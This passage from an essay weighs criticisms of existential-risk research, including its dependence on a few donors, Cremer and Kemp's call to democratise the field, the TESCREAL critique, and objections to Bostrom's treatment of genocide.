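Much of the field's money has come from a few rich people. Cremer and Kemp report that Open Philanthropy, founded by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given FHI more than $14 million by December 2021. Open Philanthropy had also given $99 million for work on biosecurity and pandemics and $196 million for work on risks from AI, though some of the AI work had nothing to do with existential risk. Elon Musk also gave money to FHI, and $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute. Cremer and Kemp present these sums as an indication of where the money comes from, not a full account.

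The sums show that the field depends on a few donors, but not that the donors changed anyone's conclusions. To show that they did, someone would have to compare researchers who worked on the same question with and without the donors' money.

There is some evidence of a subtler effect. When Cremer and Kemp released their paper, Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that they had lost sleep, friends and collaborators over it. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, which had gone through 28 versions. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to stop them from publishing it, largely because they feared it would offend donors. Cremer added that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was justified.

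Several funders replied in the discussion. MacAskill apologised for what Cremer and her co-author had been through and offered to pay for more criticism of longtermism. Another funder promised not to hold the paper against them or their institutions, and a third commenter said that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy. These assurances are welcome, but researchers who believe that criticism will cost them their grants may still keep quiet, even when donors would be glad to hear it. The published literature would then show more agreement than exists. Cremer reported that many people had privately thanked the two of them for saying what they themselves would not dare to write.

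### The harsher critics

Other critics attack the field's origins and character as well as its methods. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from the research institute DAIR, introduces a paper by Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and Émile Torres. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share roots in twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, and that they drive the race to build general AI.

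The critics' history of the field has some basis in FHI's early subject matter. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until civilisation could no longer sustain itself. He thought other developments would make this irrelevant long before evolution had much effect. Readers have good reason to look for such assumptions elsewhere in his work. But an idea can be true whatever its origin. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists of every political view still use.

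The label also groups people who disagree. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes the beliefs as only loosely connected and asks whether the term is informative. Grouping by association can go wrong, as when Bareis and colleagues write that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk from AI into American policy. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) opposes a campaign against technology and names "existential risk" as part of it.

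In *Endgame Philosophy*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object more specifically to Bostrom's treatment of genocide. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom classified genocide as a local disaster and wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Schuster and Woods find this callous and argue that genocide is existential because its perpetrators try to change permanently what kinds of human life can exist. They also object to a 2013 graph of world population, on which Bostrom noted that two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register".

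Bostrom called such events tragic for the people affected. A separate category for disasters that end everything is useful, because if "existential" also covered every genocide, researchers would need another word for extinction. But Schuster and Woods are right that his category affects whose suffering gets attention, especially when donors treat existential risks as the most important. They are also right that the field has neglected research on how genocides happen and how people survive them. That research could help anyone studying how a society might destroy itself or recover.

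Schuster and Woods also quote a definition from Torres's time as a longtermist. It describes an existential risk as anything that permanently stops us from using much of our "cosmic endowment of negentropy", roughly the usable energy of the universe, to create astronomical amounts of value. Neither Torres's earlier view nor the later rejection of it is evidence about how likely extinction is.

Grba mixes personal criticism with argument more freely. He suggests that people in the technology industry often lack psychological maturity, which has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. He also says that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would emerge, but a chapter of *Superintelligence* covers possible routes, including machine learning and brain simulation. His better objection, which doesn't depend on his opinion of engineers, is that plans to align AI with human interests often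 assume that those interests agree.

The critics' work should be judged by the same standard. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that a journal issue's editors argued that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology constrain what computer scientists can publish. The issue, on AI and power, included work on the culture of AI safety. Dismissing that work because of the editors' politics would be the same mistake as dismissing FHI's papers because of its donors. Funding and politics are good reasons to check an argument more carefully, but the argument still has to be judged by its steps.

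### Whether an unrepresentative group can be right

Defenders of the field point out that all research on risk contains values. Suppose that one disease kills 100 people aged 80 who would otherwise have lived for ten more years, and another kills 50 people aged 20 who would have lived for 60 more. The first causes more deaths, but the second takes away more years of life, 3,000 compared with 1,000. A health ministry has to choose which number matters more, and nobody concludes from this that medical statistics are merely politics. This is a good answer to anyone who demands research without values, but Cremer and Kemp instead want people to be able to see the values and disagree with them.

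A small, unrepresentative group can also be right. Volcanologists aren't typical of humanity, but a public vote wouldn't improve their account of a volcano. Cremer and Kemp accept that being unrepresentative doesn't make the field's beliefs wrong, but they argue that relying on one group is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is correct. Their case is stronger for values than for facts, because observations can show that a volcanologist's forecast was wrong but not that total utilitarianism is mistaken.

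On the EA Forum, one commenter defended the field as a case of specialisation. People who care most about the distant future study extinction, others study poverty or justice, and each group has the most influence over the subject it values most. Another replied that this works only while the specialists' advice affects few other people. A longtermist can study galaxies without anyone's permission, but worldwide surveillance would affect billions of people who don't share the longtermist's values. The first commenter answered that democratic governments consult many groups before they adopt such a policy, which is often true, though less so in an emergency.

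Another commenter, Rubi, thought *Democratising Risk* tried to cover too much and often cited objections without arguing for them. Rubi complained that it ignored the case for developing safer technologies first and never explained how a democracy could represent people who aren't yet born. Cremer and Kemp replied that they had meant to list unanswered questions, much like a research agenda, and that hardly any peer-reviewed work supported the policy Rubi was defending. The reply is fair, but it doesn't answer the point about future people. They can't vote, and a majority of today's voters might accept a danger that falls mainly on later generations.

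Cremer and Kemp make three arguments for giving the public more say. The first is that humanity's future is a communal project, so people who will bear a risk should help decide whether to take it. The second is that democracy limits harm, because voters are unlikely to accept extreme measures or dangers that could kill many of them. The third is that diverse groups make better judgements, and here they cite mathematical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page and encouraging results from citizens' assemblies. The 2022 forecasting tournament only partly supports the third argument, because combining forecasts improved accuracy but members of the public did far worse than experts and superforecasters.

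Those results suggest a division of labour. Since a citizens' assembly has no special skill at estimating the chance that an engineered virus could kill everyone, it could ask several groups of specialists who disagree with one another. But expertise in such risks gives the specialists no special authority to decide whether a stable society that never leaves the Earth would be a success, or how much freedom people should give up to make extinction less likely.
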